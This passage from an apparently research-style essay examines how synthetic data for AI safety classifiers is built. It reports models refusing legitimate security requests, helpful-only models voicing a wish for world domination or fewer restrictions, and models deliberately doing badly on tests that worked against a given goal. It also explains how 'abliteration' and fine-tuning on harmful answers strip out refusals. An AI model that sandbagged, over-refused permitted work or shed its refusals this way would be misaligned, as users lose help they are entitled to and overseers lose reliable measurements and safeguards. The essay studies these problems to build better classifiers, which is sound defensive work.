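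If nobody makes those decisions, they are left to the generator. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that a model simply asked for "unsafe" examples will follow the standards from its own training instead of the organization's policy. Sharma and colleagues saw a related problem in classifiers, which performed worse when they started from a model already trained to be harmless than when they started from one without such training. They suggest this is probably because the model kept its own broader definition of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous.

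*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) gives two mild examples of models settling a vague rule. In its method, one model writes an example for an assigned label, another argues for that label, and two more act as judges. In one case, the rule concerned health advice, and the generated example explained what a vaccine adjuvant is (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response) and was labelled "no health advice". One judge disagreed at first but changed its verdict after reading the others' arguments. The example could then enter the training data as a clear case, although the models had only agreed on a definition of "advice" that the rule didn't contain.

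The other rule required a customer service agent to send a set message if a user "repeats or rephrases the same message 3 times". In the generated example, a user asked whether adding more legs to a bet would increase the payout, then whether it would decrease it, then whether removing legs would lower it. The judges couldn't agree on whether these were the same message, so the generator dropped the second question and added an unrelated one at the end, about cashing out early. With only two similar questions left, the user had not sent the same message three times on either reading. The example therefore no longer tested whether a reversed question counts as a rephrasing, and the classifier could treat one either way.

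Reviewing such disagreements can reveal problems with a policy or its prompt. HaloGuard's developers keep records of the examples that their checks reject or rewrite. When examples meant to be harmless repeatedly contain usable instructions for causing harm under one policy, the developers treat this as a sign that the policy or its prompt needs rewriting, because filtering out the bad examples would not fix the cause.

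## Helpful-only models as generators

Even if a policy fully describes what to block and what to allow, the resulting dataset can be lopsided if the model generating it refuses to write one of the two kinds of dialogue. Martin and Roger use a helpful-only model to avoid this. Some steps in the argument for that choice have better evidence than others.

### What counts as helpful-only

Sharma and colleagues define a helpful-only model as one that developers optimize to be helpful, without the training that would make it harmless. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, define it more strongly, as a model trained to comply with all requests, regardless of ethics or harm.

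The two definitions don't always cover the same models. A base model has only learned to predict text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Khursheed and colleagues taught several open base models to follow instructions using only harmless math problems. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful requests, although this training contained no refusals. They may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their original training text. Leaving out harmlessness training therefore doesn't always produce a model that complies, and a developer may have to train for compliance directly.

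An ordinary chat model with a permissive system prompt is a weaker substitute for a helpful-only model. The developer can explain that the output will train a safety classifier, and the model may then write some of what it would otherwise refuse. But its refusal training, rather than the developer's policy, still determines what it won't write.

Outsiders have also removed refusals from open models after their release, by training the models further on compliant answers or by "abliteration", which edits a model's weights to delete the internal signal that goes with refusing. These models differ from a company's own helpful-only models partly in the care and resources that went into them. Sharma and colleagues say one helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Haiku came from "additional training to only be helpful", which suggests that Anthropic also sometimes removes refusals from an already trained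 model.

That version of Haiku was also a worse starting point for training a classifier than the base model. A helpful-only model is suited to writing the dialogues, but not to being trained on them as a classifier.

### Why an ordinary model falls short

Ordinary models refuse forbidden requests or give softened answers. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods of judging harmful answers, found that models often refused simple harmful requests and answered more complex ones with warnings or a change of subject, so it used "unaligned" models and jailbreaks to produce its harmful examples.

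A softened answer can damage a dataset more than a refusal because it's harder to spot. If the dialogue keeps its block label, the classifier learns to block harmless advice.

The missing dialogues would also be concentrated in the categories where a false negative does the most harm. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read both images and text, child sexual exploitation and suicide or self-harm drew the strongest refusals from nearly every family of models. Answering questions about images is a different task from writing training data, but refusals would probably be strongest on the same subjects.

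Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, ran into this problem while building a Polish safety classifier. Most of their training texts were statements, so they asked an ordinary OpenAI model, accessed through Microsoft's Azure service, to write more that were phrased as commands to a chatbot. This gave them 340 texts about crime and, after they removed 12 refusals, 272 with sexual content. For self-harm, Azure's content filter let through only 14 of 200 generation requests. At that rate, 200 texts would have taken nearly 2,900 requests, and the filter would probably have passed only the mildest texts.

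They chose not to work around the filter and used templates instead. A program combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts into 200 grammatical sentences. A mild example about account snooping might combine "explain how to", "open", "my flatmate's email" and "while she's away". Four lists of six entries each would give 1,296 sentences, but all would have the same structure and none would have a backstory, a hint or a typo. A classifier could learn to recognize that structure and miss the same request worded differently.

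Baszta supports the case for helpful-only models less directly than it appears to. Its texts were short requests without answers, and the model refused to write only about 4% of those with sexual content (12 of 284, if the team removed nothing else). In the self-harm category, a filter in front of the model blocked the prompts. The same filter would have blocked them for a helpful-only model, so a developer needs both a model that complies and a way to run it unfiltered.

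Suppose a few refusals get into the data, appearing in 30 of 1,000 block dialogues and none of 1,000 allow dialogues. Every dialogue with a refusal is then labelled block, so the classifier can get those 30 right by recognizing an apology, without considering what the user asked for.

The opposite labelling also causes problems. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a widely used training set in which each answer has its own label. Of its 21,286 answers to harmful requests, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. Each label is reasonable on its own, but the set has no example of an answer that states a refusal and then provides the harmful content anyway.

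Feng and colleagues found that adding refusal wording to a harmful answer could change a classifier's verdict to harmless. For a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three refusal phrases changed the verdict on 38% of the harmful answers in one test. Sentences that didn't refuse anything changed the verdict on less than 1%. A classifier can wrongly learn to predict a label from refusal wording if all the refusals in its training data have that label.

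Feng and colleagues mention that developers often have an ordinary model write the harmless answers and an unaligned model write the harmful ones. A classifier trained on these answers could learn to tell the two models apart by their style. This is another reason to use a helpful-only model, which can write both kinds of answer, as it does in Martin and Roger's pipeline, so that style is a much weaker clue to the label.

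### Catching the refusals that remain

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so Sharma and colleagues call filtering out such text "crucial". But they caution that they didn't test all of their practical advice in controlled experiments, so it isn't clear how many leftover refusals would make a classifier worse.

The simplest filter searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot help with that". *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compares this method with a Llama-based safety classifier on 50 answers that people had labelled by hand. The overall scores imply that 25 of the answers were refusals. The phrase list caught 9 of these and never mistook a compliant answer for a refusal. The classifier caught 21 but also counted 3 of the 25 compliant answers as refusals.

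With so few answers, these rates are rough, but they show the trade-off. At the same rates, if 50 of 1,000 block dialogues contained refusals, the phrase list would leave 32 of the refusals and discard no good dialogues. The classifier would leave only 8 refusals but discard 114 of the 950 good dialogues. Many of those 114 would probably contain answers in which the harm is mild or well hidden, since a safety classifier is most likely to mistake such answers for refusals. These answers make valuable training examples.

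Phrase lists are even less reliable in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a Swahili refusal from a model that the developers were using to translate their examples. The refusal got past an English phrase filter and entered the data with a harmless label. The developers now convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare it with 16 standard refusals, some in other languages. Refusals in various languages have similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.95, while genuine translations score between 0.40 and 0.61. The filter drops anything above 0.72.

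Some answers both refuse and comply. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges refusals, and under them most such answers don't count as refusals. These include answers that decline but still provide usable content, give a warning first, or answer only part of the request.

A filter with these rules would keep mixed answers among the block dialogues. This could be useful because the classifier would get examples that combine refusal wording with harmful content, which WildGuardMix lacks. But the rules also count most garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so the developer needs a separate check for those. The first question in Martin and Roger's grading prompt, whether the response violates the policy, could serve as that check.

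### Faults other than refusal

Khursheed and colleagues tested five existing models: helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and Jinx, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Most of them complied with almost every request in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, but they had other problems. The first two columns of the table are findings, and the third is an inference about how each fault could affect synthetic dialogues.

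| Fault | Helpful-only models that showed it | Possible effect on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5 often, Opus 4.5 sometimes | Refusals or gaps on the block side |
| Expressing regret when asked about a harmful answer | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 | Little in two-message dialogues, apologies in longer ones |
| Agreeing with users' delusions | Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, abliterated Qwen | Allow answers that endorse false beliefs |
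| Helping with harm despite a system prompt to refuse | Most of the five | No easy way to generate refusals on purpose |
| Broader misalignment | Jinx, Sonnet 4, abliterated Qwen | Bad advice in allow answers |
| Answers slanted towards the Chinese Communist Party | Jinx, abliterated Qwen | Slanted allow dialogues about politics |

"Broader misalignment" covers a wide range of behavior. In reply to a set of eight questions, Jinx often suggested dangerous or criminal acts and expressed a desire for world domination. Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and most of those expressed a desire for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

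The damage such answers would do to a dataset depends on the policy. Suppose the IT manager asks how to close the former employee's account, and the answer adds that he can ignore the rules on keeping business records. This is bad advice, but it doesn't violate a policy on cybercrime, so allow is still the right label. Under a broad policy that also covers illegal business conduct, that label would be wrong. A grader that checks each answer against the policy should catch most of these errors.

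Agreement with delusions is more worrying for a mental health policy, where the allow side should consist of supportive answers that don't reinforce false beliefs. Khursheed and colleagues also found that many helpful-only models were less caring. In one test, when users described a breakup or a death and then asked about something unrelated, ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. If all the allow answers in a dataset lack this sympathy, the classifier has no examples of the warmer style that the deployed assistant probably uses.

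The models couldn't reliably switch to refusing in response to system prompts. They followed other system prompts, so there's no reason to expect trouble with personas, scenarios or output formats. A developer who wants some refusals in the dataset would have to get them from an ordinary model, and the data would again come from two models.

To find out where the faults come from, Khursheed and colleagues trained their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained on examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with math problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models had many of the same faults. When they replaced the compliance examples with an equal amount of harmless data, they saw no serious misalignment, which suggests that the compliance examples were responsible.

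They then added what they call character training. They wrote a constitution that describes how a helpful-only model should behave and trained the models on questions about it. They also trained some versions on synthetic documents based on the constitution. These models still complied with harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, expressed less regret and were better at refusing when the system prompt required it. The Qwen versions also gave fewer censored answers.

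The models still often agreed with delusions. Those trained on synthetic documents deliberately did badly on arithmetic tests more often when a good score would have worked against a goal they had been given. Their other faults were worse when the models answered without reasoning first.

The improved response to system prompts may be the most useful change for generating dialogues. One model could write compliant answers under one prompt and refusals under another, so the developer wouldn't need a second model. Khursheed and colleagues did their compliance training entirely in English, but their Qwen models also complied with harmful requests in Chinese. A generator like this could write block dialogues directly in other languages, without a translation model that might refuse.

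### Harmful answers on file

Block dialogues are dangerous to store. Martin and Roger's prompt asks for detailed, step-by-step answers, and one of their two policies concerns chemical weapons. A good generator therefore produces the material that the classifier is meant to keep from users, and anyone with access to the stored dialogues can read it.

People could also train a model on the block dialogues. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful examples can severely weaken a model's refusals. In three models that write code, the internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before, but this no longer reliably led to a refusal. Khursheed and colleagues' compliance examples had the same form as block dialogues, a harmful request followed by an answer that fulfills it. A leaked file could therefore help someone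 remove the refusals from an open model. A company could do the same to its own assistant by accident if the file got mixed into the assistant's training data.

The classifier itself may also need protection, depending on how the developer trains it. Martin and Roger's training counts only the final "1" or "0", so their classifier gets no practice in writing the answers it reads. Sharma and colleagues train their answer classifier to minimize a sum of two kinds of error:

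total error = λ × (error in predicting the text) + (error in the harmfulness scores)

λ sets the weight of the first part, which is meant to stabilize training. But that part also trains the model to predict the next word of every answer in the dataset, including the harmful ones. Someone who stole the classifier might be able to recover some of that text from it. Sharma and colleagues don't discuss this risk, and it may be small compared with the risk of losing the dataset.

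Górski and colleagues store their synthetic texts with restricted access and ask users to treat them as sensitive. The texts are also less dangerous because they are short requests without instructions. HaloGuard also classifies only requests, so its developers never need to generate a harmful answer. But such a classifier can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

Access is a further obstacle. Anthropic has helpful-only versions of its own models, and the studies by Martin and Roger and by Khursheed and colleagues both came out of its fellowship program. Most other researchers have to use open models with the refusals removed. Khursheed and colleagues included two of these among the five models they tested. Jinx was the most misaligned of the five, and the abliterated Qwen gave heavily slanted answers about China. An outside team could train a better model with the character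 training method, but it would first need compliant answers to harmful requests, which are what it wanted the generator to produce.

The law can also rule out a category altogether. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lists three reasons to use synthetic data: some harmful content is scarce, some is legally restricted, and some is unsafe for human annotators to produce. A helpful-only model solves the first problem and eases the third, although people who check the results still have to read them. It doesn't solve the second, because a legal restriction may apply to generated material too. The clearest example is sexual content involving children, which was also one of the two categories that ordinary models refused most strongly in *DUAL-Bench*. Here, a developer may be limited to short, non-graphic requests for block examples, like those Górski and colleagues were careful to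 use, and to full dialogues about prevention or victim support for allow examples.

### When the deployed model refuses

Even a perfect helpful-only generator leaves a gap in the training data. The assistant in the finished product will usually be an ordinary model, which refuses many forbidden requests and some permitted ones. Martin and Roger's dataset contains only two of the four possible combinations:

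| | Assistant complies | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request | Many examples, labelled block | No examples |
| Permitted request | Many examples, labelled allow | No examples |

If the assistant refuses most openly forbidden requests, most of the forbidden conversations the classifier receives in use will come from the top right cell, where it has no training examples. Its training data includes many similar requests, but always with compliant answers.

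The correct label for that cell depends on what the classifier is for. Martin and Roger label a dialogue by whether the user is seeking help with causing harm, so a dialogue in which the user does this should be labeled block even if the assistant refuses. A developer who only wants to stop harmful text from reaching users would label the same dialogue allow, because a refusal contains no harmful text.

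In the training data, the request and the answer always fall on the same side of the policy, so the classifier can learn to predict the label from either. A classifier that relies on the request will flag a conversation in which the assistant refuses a request that violates the policy, while one that relies on the answer will probably allow it. The two could still get identical scores on a test set from the same generator.

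Sharma and colleagues partly avoid this problem by generating both harmful and harmless answers to each request, so their answer classifier can't infer the label from the subject alone. However, the filter still removes refusals from the harmless answers.

Other developers add refusals deliberately. The Nemotron team uses its synthetic data mainly for refusals and jailbreak patterns. The 5,200 harmless answers added to Aegis2, another training set, include refusals as well as answers that explain the danger, offer a different kind of help or change the subject. Feng and colleagues tested two classifiers trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it. Refusal wording changed their verdicts on only about 5% of harmful answers, hardly more than neutral sentences did. These classifiers also differ in other ways from the one trained on WildGuardMix, so the added answers may not fully explain the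 result.

Developers can filter out accidental refusals, which have whatever label the generator was writing for, and still add deliberate refusals with a label they have chosen. Also including refusals of permitted requests would keep a classifier from predicting the label from the wording of a refusal alone.

A developer could check an existing classifier by replacing the answers in test dialogues with refusals and comparing the scores before and after. A sharp drop for forbidden requests would mean that the classifier relies mostly on the answer. A rise for permitted requests would mean that it treats refusals as a sign of harm. Martin and Roger don't report such a test. It would need no new harmful text or helpful-only model, since any ordinary assistant can write the refusals.

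## Personas that fit both permitted and forbidden requests

Martin and Roger asked for ambiguous personas, such as the IT manager, who could plausibly send both permitted and forbidden requests. A criminal hacker and a school teacher are stereotypes, because most readers would expect the hacker to ask how to break into an account and the teacher to ask how to choose a safe password. In practice, either might ask both questions.

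Martin and Roger didn't train a second classifier on stereotyped personas for comparison, so the case for ambiguous personas rests on reasoning and on evidence from other settings.

### How a persona becomes a shortcut

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how a model comes to rely on a shortcut during training. The larger the model's error on an example, the more training adjusts the model. Once an easy clue lets the model label most examples correctly and confidently, those examples produce hardly any error, so they do little to teach it the features that matter. The model then tends to memorize the few examples in which the clue fails.

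A persona's vocabulary and tone can give away a dialogue's label. Suppose the user is a hacker in every block dialogue and a teacher in every allow dialogue. The hackers would probably use slang and the names of tools, while the teachers would write full sentences and mention their students. A classifier could then label every dialogue correctly from these cues alone, regardless of the request. In use, it would give a low score to a forbidden request that opened with "I teach year 5", which anybody can type. It would also block a teenager who wrote in slang about his own forgotten password.

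Classifiers for malicious prompts have learned clues of this kind from the origin of their data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a simple model could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, using a language model's internal features. Of the safety classifier's 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts. Classifiers also learned to use the refusal wording that Feng and colleagues studied as a clue, because it matched the label in their training data.

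Evidence also suggests that personas matter less than people have assumed. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 chat models 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability, and counted how often the models wrongly refused harmless tasks. Some personas increased refusals in some models, but the effect shrank as models became more capable. However, these models had not been trained on data in which the persona predicted the label. The result suggests that a capable model may start with little of this bias, but it could still learn the bias from such data.

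### Balance comes from crossing

Because Martin and Roger's pipeline uses every persona with every scenario in both cases, each persona gets up to 200 × 15 = 3,000 block dialogues and 3,000 allow dialogues:

P(block | persona) = 3,000 / 6,000 = 0.5

All ten personas are crossed with the cases, so knowing which persona the generator received doesn't help predict the label. Making the personas ambiguous adds nothing to this balance, which would be the same with ten criminal hackers.

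An ambiguous persona can plausibly make both permitted and forbidden requests. To write 3,000 allow dialogues for a criminal hacker, the generator would have to have him ask about privacy training and compliance rules, and it might well drop the persona and write neutral requests instead. The hacker's vocabulary would then appear mostly in block dialogues, even though the records listed him equally often on both sides. If slang appeared in 60% of his 3,000 block dialogues and 20% of his 3,000 allow dialogues, that would be 1,800 against 600, so any of his dialogues that contained slang would have a 75% chance of being a block dialogue.

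An IT manager persona gives the generator ordinary details to use in both allow and block dialogues. Phrases such as "our laptop" and "one of our accountants" fit a request to close an account as easily as a request to spy on one. A developer can check whether each persona fits both kinds of dialogue by counting how often its typical words appear in each.

### How filtering can undo the balance

Even a fully crossed dataset can become unbalanced when the filter removes dialogues. Suppose the generator keeps making a retired teacher's forbidden requests too innocent, so the filter drops 30% of her block dialogues but only 5% of her allow dialogues. Suppose it also keeps turning a freelance web developer's permitted questions into attacks, so the filter drops more of his allow dialogues than his block dialogues.

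| Persona | Block dialogues kept | Allow dialogues kept | Block share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher | 2,100 of 3,000 | 2,850 of 3,000 | 42% |
| Web developer | 2,850 of 3,000 | 2,100 of 3,000 | 58% |

The teacher's block share has fallen from 50% to 42% and now differs from the web developer's. A classifier that looked only at the persona could therefore label 58% of these dialogues correctly. The persona is a weak clue compared with the request itself, but it would make the classifier slightly more likely to block web developers' requests for no good reason. If every persona had lost the same proportions, the drop would be harmless, because the persona would still not predict the label.

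These percentages are invented, and Martin and Roger don't report how many dialogues they filtered out for each persona or label. The dialogues their generator failed to produce may also have been spread unevenly across personas and labels.

A developer can rebalance the teacher's block and allow dialogues in several ways. Discarding 750 of her allow dialogues at random would leave 2,100 on each side. Generating about 1,070 more block dialogues would add roughly 750 after filtering. The developer could also weight each of her block dialogues by 1.18 and each allow dialogue by 0.87 in training, so that both sides count equally.

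According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, such rebalancing is the main remedy for shortcuts, but it often requires knowing in advance which clue to balance. This is easy for personas because the pipeline can record which one it used for each dialogue. But the wording can still differ when the counts are equal. For example, if the filter keeps only the teacher's most blatant forbidden requests, her block dialogues will sound different from her allow dialogues.

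### When it should matter who is asking

The main objection is that the user's identity is sometimes relevant. The cybercrime policy itself counts "professional context" and implied authorization as reasons to allow a request. Security professionals probably ask more legitimate questions about attacks than other people, so a classifier that ignores a user's job discards some information.

Dialogue designers should separate a person's background from their authorization. "I run IT for a small firm" is background, and it is equally true whether the IT manager is closing a former employee's account or reading her private email. "She asked me to save the photos from her old account" is authorization, because it concerns permission to do a particular thing with a particular account. Balancing personas across block and allow dialogues makes background useless for predicting the label, while stated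 authorization can still be more common in allow dialogues, as the policy requires. Users can lie about either, but a claim of authorization is specific enough that the rest of the request can contradict it, as when the user adds "without her noticing".

Some classifiers can already track closely whether an action is authorized. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 scenarios in which an AI agent is about to take an action such as issuing a refund. Each scenario has four versions, two lawful and two forbidden, with the same operation but different evidence of permission. For example, a refund is lawful while the agent's permission to issue it is active and forbidden once somebody has withdrawn that permission. A classifier that always allows refunds, or always blocks them, gets half of the versions wrong.

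Of the eight systems that Jing and colleagues tested, two labelled all 160 test cases correctly: Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a policy the developer supplies. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list of harmful content, allowed all 80 lawful operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Its list doesn't account for permission, and a refund isn't harmful content even when it is forbidden.

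A second test used 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, which tend to involve longer chains of permission. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them. GPT-OSS Safeguard was right on 84.2%, mostly because it denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests. One denial stopped an employee from viewing an expense she had submitted. The model's perfect score on the simpler cases therefore didn't show that it could work out indirect permission.

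Jing and colleagues' systems received the evidence of permission along with the request, whereas a chat classifier usually has only the user's claim. One alternative is to establish permission outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a program that gives developers and security teams access to the cybersecurity capabilities of the company's models. A classifier could apply a different policy to these users without judging whether their stories are true.

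Without that kind of check, a model may learn to distrust all claims of permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three chat models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from many attackers' false claims of authorization to treat the claim itself as suspicious.

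The students may have mentioned authorization mainly when their requests sounded dangerous, which would also raise the refusal rate. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the authorization claims and tried again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They say the models had already refused the requests they rephrased, so part of the drop could come from having a second try. The sample is also small, since the refusal rates imply that only about 135 requests mentioned authorization. The refusal rate was 50% for requests that also contained words such as "exploit", but there were only about ten of these.

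Separating background from authorization also exposes a conflict in the cybercrime policy. The policy for Martin and Roger's classifier counts "professional context" as a reason to allow a request, but their balanced personas give the classifier thousands of examples in which the user's job doesn't affect the label. Martin and Roger don't report which had more influence. A policy could avoid the conflict by naming professional tasks, such as preparing for a compliance audit, rather than the person's profession.

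### A fixed request in different conversations

To find out whether a classifier relies on background, a developer would need to keep the request the same and change only its context. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Request, Different Boundary* by varying the preceding conversation. They tested chat models, not classifiers, and didn't vary who was asking, but the same design would work for personas.

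Yang and colleagues took 150 real questions from a security forum. Three experts sorted them into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk questions. The researchers gave each question to eight models, both on its own and after an invented history in which the assistant had twice refused or twice accepted it. They counted how often the models gave the full help requested, rather than limited help, a refusal or a block by the company running the model.

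| What came before an ambiguous question | Full help |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 301 of 400 (75.3%) |
| Two invented refusals | 231 of 400 (57.8%) |
| Two invented acceptances | 324 of 400 (81.0%) |

The invented refusals had hardly any effect on benign questions, where the models still gave full help 397 times out of 400. Context mattered most when the question was ambiguous. In a smaller test with 20 ambiguous questions, the models gave full help 108 times out of 160 when the history showed an unrelated request about resetting a password being accepted, compared with 67 times when it showed refusals.

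In a third setting, the conversation moved from an explanation to an assessment and then to a limited demonstration, before the user asked for another demonstration. The rate of full help fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, even though gradual requests like these are a common way to wear down a model's refusals. It fell for six models and rose for two. When the last message said that the demonstration hadn't worked, the rate was 60.3%.

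When Yang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with several answers per question, they again found the gap between accepted and refused histories, but not the small advantage of an accepted history over no history. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight tested models, also did most of the grading, which could have introduced some bias, although the experts confirmed all 200 grades they reviewed.

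The study also shows how experts handle claims of permission. One user wanted to test the login page of "my website" with login attempts that appeared to come from many places. The experts classified the question as high-risk despite the claim of ownership, because the technique would get around a limit on login attempts. The team recorded phrases such as "my server" as claimed authorization, separate from authorization supported by something else in the question. The cybercrime policy doesn't make this distinction and accepts "my system" as a reason to allow.

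For personas, the design would keep a request and its answer word for word and change only the phrase describing the person, for example from "I run IT for a small firm" to "I'm a retired teacher". Any consistent difference in the scores would show that the classifier was using the person's background.

### How little ten personas cover

Ten personas can be balanced and still leave out most kinds of user. If 5% of users share some trait, such as writing in a second language, the chance that ten randomly chosen users all lack it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Personas from a language model probably cover fewer kinds of user than a random sample would, because the model tends to generate the same few types.

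*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross et al., 2026) found that a model asked for diverse personas usually produces ones that cluster around stereotypes. The paper tested several ways of generating personas by comparing the personas' answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 1,000 real people. A hundred personas from a standard generator covered 44% of the range of human answers, and personas that were only a name covered 28%. The paper's best generator covered 63%, while real people outside the comparison group covered 91% under the same scoring.

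The missing personas matter especially for block dialogues. When Paglieri and colleagues simulated a car crash, the personas from the standard methods stayed polite and cooperative even after a distracted driver had badly damaged their cars. A generator with the same bias would write few requests from angry or vindictive people, who presumably send some real forbidden requests.

With their improved generators, the developer names the dimensions along which people should differ, and a program spreads the personas across them before a model writes the descriptions. The variety therefore doesn't depend on instructing a model to vary the personas. For the cybercrime policy, the dimensions might be technical skill, mood and relationship to the account's owner. This would guarantee, for instance, that some users are both unskilled and angry.

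Using more personas does not by itself ensure varied prompts. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) presented Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas derived from web pages and meant to draw out more of what a model knows by having it write from many points of view. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared prompts written for such personas with prompts written by people and found that the synthetic ones were more repetitive on all five of their measures.

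Kambhatla and colleagues also tested whether more detailed personas help. They had models answer creative-writing prompts with a detailed persona, such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and with a short version, "a PR manager". Personas made the wording more varied in larger models, but the extra detail made no noticeable difference. The two answers tended to be more alike when the writing prompt was longer, which the researchers take as a sign that detailed instructions override the persona. Martin and Roger's generator receives a full policy and a specific scenario along with its one-sentence persona, so the persona may have only a small influence on what it writes.

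Longer descriptions don't necessarily change the generator's writing style either. *Synonymix* (2026) describes synthetic life stories that differed in their facts but had much the same structure and style. Several mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor". Sampling less likely outputs from the model didn't remove the resemblance.

This somewhat weakens the argument for ambiguous personas. If a one-sentence persona barely affects how the generator writes, even a criminal hacker persona might leave few stylistic traces for a classifier to learn. The remaining traces would mostly be facts, such as a job or a mention of students, which a developer can find more easily than style.

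### Stereotypes in model-written personas

Martin and Roger's prompt rules out only the clichés that reveal the label, and models produce many other stereotypes. Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025), in *The Impostor is Among Us*, showed 54 people ten personas written by specialists in interface design and ten written by GPT-4o. Participants found GPT-4o's personas more informative and consistent, but noted that they tended to follow stereotypes. Because the study used only ten personas of each kind, the result may depend partly on the particular personas.

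Some of these stereotypes link hostility to particular groups. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models invent people from personality scores. When the researchers set psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and coldness, to its maximum, several models produced far too many LGBTQ+ and non-binary people. A developer who asks for hostile users to make the block dialogues more realistic could introduce the same association into the training data. The classifier might then give higher scores to harmless requests from people in those groups.

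Letting the model fill in more details can make the problem worse. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of each persona. One-sentence personas limit this at first, but the generator then fills in the rest while writing the dialogue, after it has been given the label. If the persona doesn't state a gender, the generator might make the person who spies on a partner a man and the person who worries about being spied on a woman. Using each persona for both permitted and forbidden cases wouldn't prevent this, because the gender would be unstated in both, but adding such details to the persona would.

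### Separating background from writing style

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) addresses both the sameness of style and some of the stereotypes. Each of its 743,010 personas has a background layer, which covers facts such as age, occupation, education and native language. A second layer describes how the person types, including capitalization, typos, abbreviations and emoji, and includes an example message.

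In early versions, the models tended to make Swiss personas watchmakers or software engineers, so Doan and colleagues had a program choose the occupation independently of the region. A model that checked the finished profiles flagged only 0.2% of them for serious stereotypes. But checking profiles one at a time can't reveal a pattern across many, since a single Swiss watchmaker is plausible. Choosing the two traits separately breaks the link between them, much as combining each persona with both permitted and forbidden cases breaks the link between persona and label.

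PersonaFactory takes existing messages and rewrites them in a persona's style, while trying to keep the request the same. On 800 messages, Doan and colleagues compared descriptions of different lengths and had a model judge the results:

| Description given to the rewriting model | Average words | Matched the persona's style | Kept the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Short, like those in Persona Hub | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
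| Full PersonaFactory profile | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

The short description was bound to do badly because it leaves out how the person writes. The personas Martin and Roger asked for also leave this out, so their generator had to rely on a general instruction to vary the style and include typos.

A developer could use this method to rewrite finished block and allow dialogues, using the same writing styles for both. The main danger is that rewriting changes the label. Under a stricter check, only about three in four of the rewritten messages in Doan and colleagues' full dataset kept exactly the same request, though nearly all kept its core. An added detail that makes no difference in ordinary chat could matter a great deal in safety classification. If rewriting added the words "before she notices" to the IT manager's question about closing an account, the question might no longer belong on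 the allow side. The developer would therefore have to grade the dialogues again after rewriting them.

How PersonaFactory assigns personas would also need to change. In one mode, it often picks the persona whose profile best matches the message, and the rewritten messages fit their personas' styles more often than when personas were chosen at random. In a safety dataset, this matching could give most questions about breaking into accounts to personas with technical jobs and most questions about passwords to office workers. The persona would then predict the label again, so a developer should assign styles at random within each label, even if some messages sound less natural.

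## Grey-area requests and where the classifier draws its line

A grey-area request divides careful readers of the policy, so the share who would block it is near one half. Suppose 20 people read the cybercrime policy and then a request from an IT manager, who asks how to search a former employee's work mailbox for messages to clients about her new job. The company's owner has ordered the search. If 11 readers would block the request and 9 would allow it, the share is 0.55 and the request is grey. If the IT manager asked how to read her private email unnoticed, the share would be close to 1, and if the question were how to close her work account, it would be close to 0, even though the persona is equally ambiguous in all three cases.

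The share measures how the 20 readers judged a request, not how many senders mean harm or how unsure the classifier is. Nearly everyone who sends a grey-area request may have an honest reason, and a classifier can be unsure about a request on which all 20 readers agree.

### Any line in the gap fits the data

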